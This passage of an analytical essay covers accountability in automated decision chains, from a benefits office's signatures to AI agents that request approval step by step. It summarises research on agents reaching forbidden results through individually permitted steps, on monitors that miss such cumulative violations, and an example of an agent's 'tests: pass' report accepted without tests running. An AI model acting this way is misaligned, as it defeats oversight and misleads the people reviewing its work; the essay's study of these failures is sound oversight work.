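|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brook | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cole | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

If the panel votes on the three premises and applies the rule, it suspends the claim. If it votes directly on the suspension, it unanimously decides to keep paying. No one has made a logical error or voted dishonestly.

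Majority voting is not the only procedure with this problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that, for linked questions like these, no procedure can do all of the following:

- allow the members to hold any consistent set of opinions
- count every member's opinion equally
- settle each question by the same rule, using only the opinions on that question
- always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements

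A group therefore has to either vote on the premises and accept whatever conclusion follows from them, or vote on the outcome and do without an agreed set of reasons for it.

Either way of voting causes trouble when the claimant asks for an explanation. If the panel votes on the outcome, it keeps paying her but has no shared reason for doing so. If it votes on the premises, it can send her a clear letter with three reasons, but every official who approved the letter believes that one of the reasons is false. She can't learn this from the letter or the recorded majorities. Somebody would have to compare each official's votes across the three questions.

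### Four signatures

The four signatures at the benefits office can produce the same result without a vote. The clerk might be sure of the records but doubt the policy, while the supervisor is sure of the policy but doubts the records, and each signs for the part they are sure of. More often, as with the hospital patient, the people who sign have no view about the outcome because the office never asks them for one.

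Managers tend to find four signatures reassuring, and some simple arithmetic shows when they should. Suppose each person makes the right judgement 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If the four people check four different premises, the chance that all of them are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

so in about a third of cases at least one of the checks is wrong. If all four people look for the *same* fault, and each of them misses it 10 per cent of the time, the chance that they all miss it is

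0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000.

These two figures measure slightly different things, so it is fairer to compare how often a given fault gets past everybody in each arrangement. When the four people check different things, only one of them is looking for any particular fault, so it gets through 1 time in 10, and the other three signatures don't lower that rate. When all four look for it and any one of them can stop the suspension, it gets through 1 time in 10,000. The individual checks are equally good in both arrangements, but the first needs all four people to be right, while the second needs only one.

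| | Four people check four premises | Four people check for one fault |
|---|---|---|
| How many must be right | All four | Any one |
| How often a given fault gets through | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| What a fifth person of the same kind adds | One more premise to get right | Ten times fewer misses |
| What the file contains | Four signatures | Four signatures |

The last row shows why people confuse the two. An auditor who opens the file sees the same thing either way, and "four people approved this" is true of both. "The batch fits the office's policy" sounds as if the supervisor checked whether each suspension was fair, although they may have checked only the suspensions' number and type. The people who sign can make the same mistake about one another. If each of them takes less care because three colleagues are also checking, and each person's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent, all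 four premises are right in only 41 per cent of cases.

Even four checks for the same fault are rarely as good as the calculation implies, because people who read the same file tend to make the same mistakes. If each person still misses 10 per cent of the faults, but half of those misses happen because the evidence isn't in the file, four checks together miss about 1 fault in 20. A hundred more checks would hardly lower that rate.

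An assessor can find out which arrangement an office has by picking a known fault and asking whether each person who signed was supposed to look for it. At the benefits office, one of the four people is supposed to check for a wrong reference number, but nobody is supposed to check for a missing hospital letter, so they will miss that fault every time, however carefully they work.

### When an AI agent asks for approval step by step

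An AI agent that asks permission before each important action divides the work in a similar way, but one person approves all the parts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies what that person needs to see.

They distinguish two kinds of violation. A *local* violation is visible in the request itself, as when an agent asks to send money to someone the user has ruled out. A *cumulative* violation is visible only when the reviewer connects the request with earlier steps. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. But several steps earlier the agent copied the raw invoice rows into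 that file, so sending it would do what the user prohibited. This differs from drift, which is a pattern across many separate decisions, because the agent reaches a single forbidden result within one task, through steps that each look permissible.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to make such results visible. It repeats the user's original instruction word for word at the top. Below that it shows the exact action awaiting approval, taken from an independent record of what the agent did rather than the agent's own description. A short statement directly above the buttons describes the action together with its history, in this case that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind that statement. The screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the instruction,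 so the reviewer has to decide.

They tested it on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke the user's instruction. The tasks involved email, calendars, shared documents and purchasing, and some were 12 steps long.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
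|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The most interesting comparison is between the bottom two rows, where reviewers had identical facts and only the arrangement differed. Reviewers approved fewer forbidden requests when the facts were organised around the consequence, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment for differences between the tasks and the people, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. Half the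 requests in the study were also forbidden, and real reviewers meet such requests far less often, so they may be less alert.

The gap between the short description and the full log is much bigger. Reviewers who saw only the description approved 55 per cent of the forbidden requests, compared with 32.5 per cent for those who could see the instruction and the history. A reviewer who sees only the next step is in the same position as the payments officer, who can confirm only that the release is correct.

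The new screen didn't help when the violation depended on a link running through several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey a long chain of files made from other files. The numbers are small, but people most need help with this type of case.

The statements shown to the volunteers were always correct, but in use, software has to work out the consequence itself. The researchers tested their monitoring program separately, and it detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without its memory of what had happened earlier in the task, it detected 16. So a program that looks at one step at a time has much the same difficulty as a person who does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources,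 lists limits on what an agent's actions may add up to as one of the two main unsolved problems in controlling agents' permissions.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that the automatic checks software teams often add after mistakes can make matters worse. They consider teams in which agents write code, automatic tests run on it, and a person gives the final approval. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision takes effect although nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Each new test gives the approver another result that takes less effort to read than the code, so a busy approver looks at the code less. The approval record is the same whether she read the code or only the test results.

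Some of those lights also mean less than they appear to. In one of the paper's illustrations, a program accepts an agent's work if the agent's report contains the words "tests: pass". The program runs no tests itself, but the next person in line treats its acceptance as a completed check. Similarly, the payments officer treats three signatures as proof that someone has considered the claimant's situation.

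Romanchuk and Bondar offer an argument and some invented examples, but no measurements. Their conclusion depends on a team not using the time that automatic tests save to read the difficult code more carefully, which it could do. They also assume that nobody is responsible for the decisions taken together. That assumption matters most because an organisation can change it most directly.

### Following each step back to a person

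When a result is bad, an investigator first has to find out who started each step. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose two measures of how far a system's records allow this. For each action that matters under the organisation's policies, they write down the *responsibility chain*, from whatever carried out the action back to the person who originally asked for it. They then compare this true chain with the part an auditor can recover from the records.

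- *Attribution Completeness* is the share of actions for which the auditor can recover the entire chain.
- *Attribution Chain Depth* is the average number of links the auditor can recover, counting from the action backwards and stopping at the first gap.

Suppose the benefits office gives an AI agent the paperwork for one suspension. The agent takes four actions that matter.

| Action | True chain, from the action backwards | Links recovered |
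|---|---|---|
| Look up the appointment | Records tool, agent, manager | 3 of 3 |
| Look for a good reason | Letter scanner, second agent, agent, manager | 1 of 4 |
| Write to the claimant | Agent, manager | 2 of 2 |
| Stop the payment | Payment tool, agent, payments officer, manager | 2 of 4 |

The auditor recovers the entire chain for two of the four actions, so Attribution Completeness is 50 per cent. Attribution Chain Depth is (3 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2 links, while the true chains average 3.25 links.

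For the second action, the records might name the letter scanner and the manager but neither of the agents between them. This still counts as one link, since the auditor can't show how the manager's request led to the scan. Such gaps are common. Nian and colleagues note that monitoring software usually records what carried out an action more reliably than the chain of requests behind it.

A depth of 2 means little without the true average beside it, because 2 would be perfect in an office where every chain had two links. Completeness gives every action the same weight. The office scores 50 per cent here, but the two chains it can't recover belong to the search for a good reason and the stopping of the payment, which are the actions the claimant cares about. Calculating either figure also requires knowing the true chains. In practice, an assessor would run a few test claims through the system,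 follow them closely, and then see how much an auditor could work out from the records alone.

A perfect score would still leave the main question open, because the chains show who passed the work to whom, and Nian and colleagues use "responsible" for tools and agents as well as for people. If every chain at the office led back to the manager, the auditor would know whom to ask, but the manager might have delegated the task in one sentence and never thought about it again.

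### Why a complete record is not a justification

An organisation that wants to show it was careful usually produces records. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, separates three things that records might establish. *Provenance* is where something came from, *traceability* is how things are connected (for example, which test belongs to which release), and *justifiability* is whether the evidence available at the time was good enough to permit the next step. Only a check of justifiability can show that the next step should not be taken, so a decision can be fully traceable even though the evidence did not justify it.

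Azarang writes about *promotion*, the point at which a company moves an AI system from testing into use. In the case that prompted the work, a company's delivery process required a test of how the system behaved, and a release passed this process on the basis of 14 evidence records. In all 14, the field for the version tested was empty. The tests had taken place and the approval followed procedure, but nothing in the records linked the tests to the version that went into use.

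Such a connection is hard to make with ordinary tools. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or run AI systems. The standard records on 21 of them include who approved a release and when. None of the platforms' standard records include a fingerprint of the AI system's whole configuration, meaning a code that changes whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its settings change. Many of the AI platforms give each configuration a version number, but some of what the number refers to can change while the number stays the same. Companies can therefore often prove that someone approved a release, but find it much harder to prove exactly what that person approved. Azarang did not test what the platforms record in practice.

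A record can also lack the one fact needed to check whether a rule was followed. Nian and colleagues allow three results when checking a rule: the system complied, it broke the rule, or nobody can tell from the record. They prove that if a rule depends on a certain fact and no entry contains that fact, the result is always "nobody can tell", however many other entries there are. The benefits office, for example, may suspend people only if they missed an appointment without a good reason, but its record has no place for reasons. Adding other details to the record would not let the office show that any of these suspensions followed the rule.

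Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, draws a related distinction between evidence that people followed a process and evidence that the process was adequate to the risk. In one example, a bank's model gives a fraudulent payment a fraud score of 0.72, and the payment goes through because the bank only reviews payments that score 0.75 or more. The log shows that the model produced a score and that the rule worked as written. It doesn't show whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for payments of this kind, because choosing the threshold was a decision about how the model and the rule fit together, and the log covers each separately.

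For the hospital patient's file, the office can establish provenance by saying where every document came from, and traceability by connecting each signature to her claim. The third level is whether the evidence justified stopping her money. It did not yet do so, because the file contained nothing about why she was absent, but no one in the chain was in a position to say this.

Software can perform some of the checks that could block a decision. For instance, it could reject a suspension if the supervisor signed on Monday and the caseworker finished on Tuesday, because the supervisor approved something that did not yet exist. Azarang includes the order of approval and evidence among the conditions for a justified promotion, but says this is a formal check that cannot show whether the approver had really considered the matter. Somebody has to ask the approver to find that out.

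### Asking for the whole story

To test for this failure, the assessor picks one outcome and asks each approver separately what happened to the person affected, from start to finish, and why it was right. The approvers shouldn't confer beforehand. The assessor notes where each explanation stops and what the approvers assume about the stages before and after their own. The assessor then asks the same question of the *owner*, the person the organisation has named as responsible for the whole chain. The chain fails the test if the organisation hasn't named an owner.

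At the benefits office the owner is the manager, and the outcome is the hospital patient's suspension.

| Person | What they can explain | Where the explanation stops |
|---|---|---|
| Records clerk | How the office knows the file is hers | Does not know why the program flagged her |
| Caseworker | Why missing an appointment can lead to suspension | Assumes the program looked for a good reason |
| Supervisor | Why the office suspends people in monthly batches | Has not considered any single claim |
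| Payments officer | When and how the payment stopped | Relies on the three earlier signatures |
| Manager | Every stage, in order | Says that the program spares people in hospital, which is false |

The approvers' answers don't count against them, because the chain is meant to divide up the work, and nobody expects the clerk to defend the benefit rules. The assessor wants to know what each approver assumes. Here the caseworker assumes that the program looked for a good reason, and the payments officer assumes that the caseworker did. By comparing their answers, the assessor can find the missing check in an afternoon without knowing the software.

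The manager's answer decides the test. She covers every stage fluently, but one link in her account is untrue, so the assessor has to compare each link with the file. It also helps to include some outcomes that an audit has found to be wrong, without telling her which they are. If she receives ten suspensions, two of them wrong, and defends all ten with equal confidence, she is reciting how the chain is supposed to work.

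The manager doesn't have to remember all 490 suspensions a month. She can have the file and a working day to make enquiries, as long as she can then explain how the parts fit together and answer further questions herself. If she can't because the vendor won't tell her how the program treats missed appointments, the chain fails, and the assessor knows where. She should also know the common patterns of error without looking anything up. Thompson wants organisations to appoint named overseers for their own structure, and says these overseers need to know about patterns and tendencies as well as particular misdeeds, including ones that have not yet caused harm.

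Thompson also points out that such a person is hard to choose, because an overseer needs to be independent of the people she oversees but learns much of what she needs to know by working closely with them. The manager configured the program and chose the vendor, so she is well informed but has reasons not to examine the program too closely. An outsider would be more independent but less well informed.

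### Whether the organisation can answer instead

A defender of the office could reply that this test is too demanding for individuals. The office as a whole knows everything relevant and can give its reasons in a letter, so perhaps it can answer for a suspension even though nobody in it can.

Pettit gave the best-known argument for taking this seriously in his 2007 article *Responsibility Incorporated*. He argued that a corporation can be morally responsible in its own right if it has enough autonomy, can judge what is right, and can control what it does in light of those judgements. The voting example supports his point about autonomy. When Adams, Brook and Cole vote on the premises, the panel concludes that it should suspend the claim. No member holds that conclusion, so it makes sense to treat it as the panel's own. A group that commits to reasoning from its earlier judgements, even where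 its members disagree, can be consistent over time in a way that a loose crowd cannot.

Pettit also worried that, without corporate responsibility, a serious harm might leave nobody to hold responsible because each member of a company had a good excuse, and that people could set up organisations with this in mind. The sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows the difficulty. On 6 March 1987 it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them had gone to another post, and the captain assumed they were closed because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had earlier asked for a warning light on the bridge, but managers had refused. The official inquiry criticised all three men and the company. But when the company stood trial for manslaughter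 in 1990, the case collapsed because English law then required proof that one sufficiently senior person was personally guilty.

John Hasnas questions whether a company can be a moral agent. In *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?*, he grants Pettit's three requirements for the sake of argument, then argues that if corporations meet them, corporations should also have the vote in a liberal democracy. He expects most people to find this absurd and to reconsider whether corporations are moral agents. A supporter of Pettit could answer that the right to vote depends on more than being responsible for one's actions, and that a company's members already have votes of their own. This seems a fair answer, but the supporter would still have to explain why responsibility comes with some of a person's standing and not the rest.

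An assessor does not have to settle whether an organisation is a moral agent. Thompson observes that courts can fine it and the public can condemn it either way, but that individuals still have to respond on its behalf and bear the consequences. If a public office is fined, taxpayers may have to pay, and claimants may suffer if services get worse.

The reply on behalf of the office has a more practical weakness. A letter can list reasons, but somebody has to answer the claimant's follow-up questions. If she writes back that she was in hospital, that person has to understand how the parts of the reasoning fit together to see how this affects the rest. If the office has such a person, then an individual can explain the outcome after all. Otherwise, the office sends her question back down the chain and returns four more partial answers. An organisation can owe an explanation, and may be the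 right party to pay compensation, but it needs somebody who understands the explanation to give it.

Defenders of corporate responsibility are right that the person who explains an outcome doesn't have to agree with it, and the test should allow for this. Cole could give the claimant a complete and truthful explanation by telling her that the panel votes on premises, that each premise had a majority, and that he voted against one of them. The claimant could then ask why the panel uses a procedure that allowed it to suspend her when all three members thought it shouldn't, and the office would need a good answer to that too.

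### Whether this lets individuals off

Thompson's main objection to blaming only the organisation is that it treats everyone inside it alike, regardless of how much they did. He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for this reason. It interviewed hundreds of people and recommended extensive reforms, but deliberately avoided saying which officials had failed. One of its chairmen later explained that naming people would have split the commission and distracted the press from everything else. Thompson understands this political reasoning but thinks the decision had serious drawbacks, because future officials learn less from a report that doesn't identify anyone's mistakes.

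On Pettit's view, a company can be responsible for an outcome while the people in it remain responsible for their own contributions. Similarly, when a manager is named as owner, the manager answers for how the parts fit together, and each approver still answers for their own part. If the clerk attaches the wrong person's wages to a file, having a named owner doesn't excuse the clerk's mistake.

Approvers in a long chain can also make the excuse that refusing would have made no difference. The payments officer might say that if she hadn't released the suspension, a colleague would have. Thompson replies that the same excuse would then work for the colleague and for anyone else who might have taken her place, so nobody would ever be responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had no replacement been available.

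How much an approver has to answer for beyond her own part depends on what she knew. A payments officer who sees only a reference number and an amount has no reason to suspect anything. But suppose she notices a hospital's address on the claimant's latest letter and releases the suspension anyway, because she considers absences the caseworker's business. Her signature is still correct, since it confirms only the release, but she knows something that nobody else in the chain knows. The claimant can fairly ask why she didn't make a telephone call to pass it on.

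## Choosing a remedy and settling who must answer

The payments officer's telephone call might have saved one claimant's money, but the office can't depend on somebody noticing a hospital's address. It has to change how it works, and it should start from the test it failed, because it could easily choose a change that doesn't fix the fault.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

| What the test found | Remedy | What speaks for it | What it costs |
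|---|---|---|---|
| The system handles some cases badly | Narrow its task | Works as soon as somebody changes a setting | Staff take back the excluded cases |
| A relevant reason never reaches the system | Add data or a rule | Corrects the fault for everyone, including people who don't complain | New data may be intrusive, and a new rule may be wrong |
| One person knows of the fault and another could stop it | Join knowledge and authority in one role | Removes the wait for someone else to act | The office depends heavily on one person |
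| Reviewers change too little | Cut the caseload | Gives people time to find errors | More salaries, or fewer decisions |
| Everyone approves a part | Appoint an owner for the whole chain | Somebody looks for checks that nobody is making | An owner without power just takes the blame |
| Affected people cannot get an answer | Open a route of challenge | Brings in facts that only they know | Comes after the harm, and helps only those who use it |
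| Nothing else works in time | Do not deploy | Prevents harm that nobody could correct | The office loses the benefits, and the old process makes mistakes too |

Narrowing the task is usually the quickest remedy. Suppose again that 60 of the month's 100 wrong flags are among 120 claims with late wage reports. If the manager stops the program from flagging those claims, she prevents up to 60 wrong suspensions a month. But caseworkers would need 40 hours to read the 120 files, and they have 25 hours in total.

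A new rule can do more harm than the fault it is meant to fix. The fruit picker's employer reports a season's pay in one month, so the office should ask the employer for the monthly figures. An engineer might instead suggest spreading the total evenly over the year, as Robodebt did. Similarly, the office can find out why the claimant missed her appointment by asking her. Obtaining a list of admissions from every hospital could provide the same fact, but it would be much more intrusive, because the office would then hold medical information about thousands of people who never missed an appointment.

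One email from the appeals officer to the manager can be enough to bring knowledge and authority together. It is safer to also let the appeals officer pause one type of suspension herself, in case the manager doesn't read the email. She shouldn't be able to change the program's other settings, because she would then hear appeals against her own choices.

Reading all 500 flagged files in full would take about 167 hours a month, so the caseworkers need about 142 more hours, or roughly one more full-time colleague. That is a small addition if full reading prevents most of the wrong suspensions, though it won't prevent those where the evidence isn't in the file.

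All of these remedies depend on the office wanting to find its faults. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation can discourage this, because an organisation that monitors its system closely collects evidence against itself, while one that barely looks can plausibly claim ignorance. A regulator can counter this by treating a failure to monitor as more serious than an error the office found and reported.

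Errors alone are a weak reason not to deploy a program, because caseworkers without one make errors too. The case for not deploying is much stronger when nobody can detect the harm in time to reverse it. For example, if someone wrongly loses a month's benefits and is evicted as a result, the office can repay the money but can't undo the eviction.

### Overseeing an agent before it acts

Several of these remedies rely on people deciding cases one at a time, which they no longer do when an AI agent takes hundreds of steps on one instruction. Baum and colleagues propose *anticipatory oversight* for such agents. The principal writes down the conditions under which the agent may act, in a document they call a *normative agenda*. The agent works within it, and afterward the principal inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. People can still intervene during the work, but the agenda specifies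 in advance when the agent must stop and ask them to.

Baum and colleagues build on Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise machines. A supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Because constant monitoring would defeat the purpose of having an agent, they move most of the supervisor's effort to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

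An agenda has four kinds of content. For the professor's secretary agent, it might include the following.

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine messages; when meetings conflict, put students before journalists |
| Limits | May decline meetings; may not send unpublished manuscripts |
| Considerations | Mentoring is one of her main duties; colleagues trust her with confidential work |
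| Triggers for human review | A second refusal to the same student; a request the agent has not seen before |

The considerations are there because rules cannot cover every case. The professor's agent may normally turn down journalists who write unasked, but that permission does not extend to one who turns out to be an old collaborator. She could not have listed every such exception in advance, and an agent that has been given the reason for a rule is more likely to recognise them.

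Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the technology:

- *Articulability*: the principal can express the agenda as reasons with exceptions, and the software preserves that structure instead of reducing it to a flat list of rules.
- *Inspectability*: the principal can compare the agent's behaviour with the agenda, across many actions as well as one at a time, in a form a person can manage to read.
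- *Modifiability*: the principal can change a single consideration, and the change reliably reaches the agent before the next inspection.

After writing an agenda, developers still have to make the agent follow it. They can train the agent to respond to the agenda, build restrictions into its decision process, or put barriers around the agent, such as a block on outgoing attachments. In one design that Baum and colleagues cite, one module works out which types of action are permissible, another picks the most useful of them, and a guard blocks anything else.

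"Answerable Control" argues that the record of deployed agents so far suggests the three requirements are not yet met. It concludes that organisations should defer using any high-risk agent that needs anticipatory oversight but can't have it.

### Which party answers for which failure

The four ways anticipatory oversight can fail, which also helped to diagnose the secretary agent's drift, point to different people.

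| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The professor never wrote that students matter most | The professor |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the software turned it into a list of approved senders | The provider |
| Compliance | The software held her instruction correctly and the agent still ignored it | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody noticed that most refusals went to students | The professor, or the provider if its records could not show the pattern |

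In every row, the refused meeting looks the same to the student and, at first, to the professor. The provider has the technical records, but it also has an interest in calling every problem a specification failure. The professor can partly protect herself by repeating the test on a closed-off copy of the agent. If the result points to a translation or compliance failure, she doesn't need to find out which, because the provider answers for both.

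The boundary between specification and translation is harder to settle. If the professor writes "be considerate to students" and the agent sends them polite refusals, the professor and the provider can each blame the other. It seems fair to expect the provider to tell users what kinds of instructions the agent can follow, and the professor to test important instructions before relying on them.

#### Shared and not divided

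A single harm can involve more than one of these failures. Suppose the agent leaks a manuscript because the professor's limits were vague and the provider's block on attachments didn't work. Baum and colleagues hold that the professor and the provider are both fully answerable, because adding another responsible person doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility. The difficulty is then that several people owe an answer, and somebody has to decide who answers first.

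The claim holds up well for answerability. If answerability were a fixed quantity, a company could halve its duty to explain by hiring a second supplier, which is absurd. But a party can be fully answerable and still be unable to give a full answer. The professor can explain her limits and the provider can explain its block, yet the author of the manuscript may get two honest replies that each refer her to the other party. The rule should therefore also require the party that dealt with the injured person to answer first and to obtain the supplier's part of the explanation for her.

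The claim also doesn't extend to everyone involved in the work. At the benefits office, the records clerk had no duty to guard against missing hospital letters, so signing alone doesn't make her fully answerable for the suspension. The claim doesn't apply to compensation either. If the leak cost the author 6,000 euros, she shouldn't receive 6,000 from each party. A court could let her recover the whole sum from either party and leave them to divide it afterwards. Baum and colleagues leave compensation as a separate question.

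#### One principal, and the risk of ritual

The account covers one person supervising one or more agents. It doesn't cover several principals who share an agent, agents that negotiate with one another, or a principal that is an institution. Most large organisations are in at least one of these situations. A principal may also have to write an employer's or funder's demands into the agenda, and then answer for limits she didn't choose.

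Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that the agenda and its inspections could become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator and changes nothing. This is likely because the professor has little time to inspect the agent's work. If the secretary agent handles 30 items an hour, it handles 1,200 in a 40-hour week, and an hour of inspection leaves 3 seconds for each. The professor would have to rely on totals and a few samples, and a tired professor can skim those as easily as a caseworker signs a flag. An assessor can test for this by asking which revisions the professor made because of something she found, then checking whether the agent's behaviour changed afterwards. An agenda that has stayed the same for a year is suspicious unless the agent's work has been very uneventful.

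### Whether control has to track reasons at all

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, agrees that people can control a machine by setting its limits in advance, but thinks this makes the demand for tracking excessive. Wood's main case is a weapon that nobody can guide or recall after launch. It recognises tanks by their radar profile, noise and vibration, and may mistake a bulldozer for one. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, launch it at night and set it to switch off after an hour. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries out its rules, and the *policy loop*, in which people set them. Wood argues that being in the policy loop is enough for meaningful control, and that requiring human control over each attack, as Article 36 did, would rule out anti-missile systems that armed forces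 already use.

Wood argues against tracking with the example of an office thermostat that learns what temperature feels right to its user. One day the user wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. A colleague with a medical condition is due to visit, and the cold could make him ill. The thermostat can't respond to that reason, yet Wood insists it is under the user's control. The user forgot about the colleague. In the same way, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and uses it with gross negligence.

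A defender of tracking can reply that the condition applies to the user and the thermostat together, and that control was incomplete because together they failed to respond to the colleague's illness. Baum and colleagues would presumably call this a specification failure, and everyone agrees that the user must answer for it. So far the dispute is largely about the word "control". But Wood has a good point against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's complaint that autonomous weapons cannot track the reasoning the law requires, because the commander's reasoning is part of the system by their own definition.

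The difference matters when the person in charge is competent but has bad aims. Wood assumes throughout that people act in good faith. Without that assumption, a weapon that does exactly what a murderous commander wants is under control in Wood's sense, though it fails tracking on Veluwenkamp's reading. Wood's sense is enough for blaming the commander, but an assessor deciding whether a system is fit to use needs Veluwenkamp's stricter sense, because the skill of a user with bad aims doesn't help the people the system affects.

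The benefits office also falls short of Wood's standard, which requires users to know a system well enough to foresee its results. The manager believes that the program spares hospital patients. Wood also distinguishes *will-extending* systems, which carry out what a person has decided, from *will-offloading* systems, to which people hand over the decision. Software that recommends targets can be will-offloading even if a human approves every strike, because the recommendation comes first and people defer to it. Wood argues this without measurements, but the experiments on wrong advice suggest the same. The office might gain more control from well-chosen limits on its program than from its four signatures.

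Baum and colleagues' view is better suited to an office program than to a missile, because a missile flies once while the program runs again next month. Anyone who keeps the program's limits after seeing their effects has made a new decision, so any account of control over a system that stays in use should include inspection.

### Long chains and software that accepts liability

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, which moves the result further from any person's intentions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose *liability firebreaks* for long chains of delegation. At points set by contract, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a trade.

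Under this scheme, liability follows the contracts. Suppose a user asks an assistant to arrange a move abroad. The assistant hires a shipping agent, which hires a customs agent, which files the wrong form, and the user's furniture is destroyed. The user claims compensation from the assistant, which claims it from the shipping agent, which claims it from the customs agent. No agent may avoid liability by blaming its subcontractor. To make this liability credible, an agent posts a bond before it starts work and loses the bond if an adjudication panel rules against it.

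Software can't accept liability in the ordinary sense, because it owns nothing and can't be summoned to court. When an agent "accepts", some person or company must already have agreed to pay. A bond still leaves someone to pay whatever it doesn't cover. If the customs agent put up 500 euros and the furniture was worth 8,000, the bond covers about 6 per cent of the loss. Under the proposal, work counts as successful unless the customer challenges it within a set period. After that, an error lowers the agent's reputation score, but the customer gets no payment.

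Legislators could change this by making an AI system a legal person with its own funds, as they did for companies. But this is less necessary than the phrase "the agent accepts liability" implies. The law firm Jones Walker describes work by Gervais and Nay that separates an entity's legal status from the attribution of its conduct. A court can attribute what an agent did to its developer or user without treating the agent as a person. Giving software its own funds could even make matters worse if it let the company behind the software limit its losses to what it had put in.

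Paying for a loss also doesn't remove the need to explain it. The firebreak would therefore work better if its first option let the agent continue only when the record names a person or company that has agreed to pay for this kind of loss, and a person who will answer questions about it. Otherwise the agent would have to return for fresh authority, much as a trigger in an agenda would require.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that too many requests for fresh authority lead to careless approval, and that the person in the chain could become a moral crumple zone. Such requests therefore have to be rare, and each has to show the principal what the whole chain is about to do.

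### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the three conditions. If the benefits office were in the EU, its program would count as high-risk, because a public authority uses it to decide who receives benefits.

| Rule | Tracking | Tracing | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to notice anomalies, reverse an output and stop the system | Providers must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits | Nothing for the people affected |
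| AI Act, Article 26 | Users must keep the input data they control relevant, and monitor the system | Overseers need competence, training and authority | Users must tell people that the system is involved |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Nothing | Nothing | People can obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Nothing | In some cases, a human must be available to intervene | In the same cases, people can give their view and contest the decision |

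Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to such systems yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Article 86's start date is less certain. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, so an office would be unwise to assume it can refuse explanations until the end of 2027.

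Even in full effect, these articles would leave gaps. Article 26 requires overseers to have both competence and authority, which is most of what tracing demands. Reed and colleagues note that most of Article 26's duties concern care and process, so users must ensure that monitoring exists but need not guarantee that nobody is harmed. A stricter duty requires users to suspend the system when they have reason to think it poses a risk. None of the three articles requires the office to name someone who can explain the whole decision chain. A person who receives a poor explanation under Article 86 must use some other law to get her money back.

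Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has restricted decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based *solely* on automated processing. Such decisions are lawful only if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them, or a law authorises them and protects the person's interests. For decisions based on consent or a contract, the article explicitly guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the outcome. A benefits office would normally act under an authorising law instead, so the safeguards would be those in that law.

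Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so four signatures appear to put the office outside it. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A claimant could make a similar argument about an office that cannot read 425 of its 500 flagged files in full.

Organisations have had little success in blaming the machine. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because whoever chooses to use such a system takes on responsibility for its output. California has had a similar rule for lawsuits since January 2026. Srinivasan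 (2026) explains that it bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule doesn't identify which of several companies should pay.

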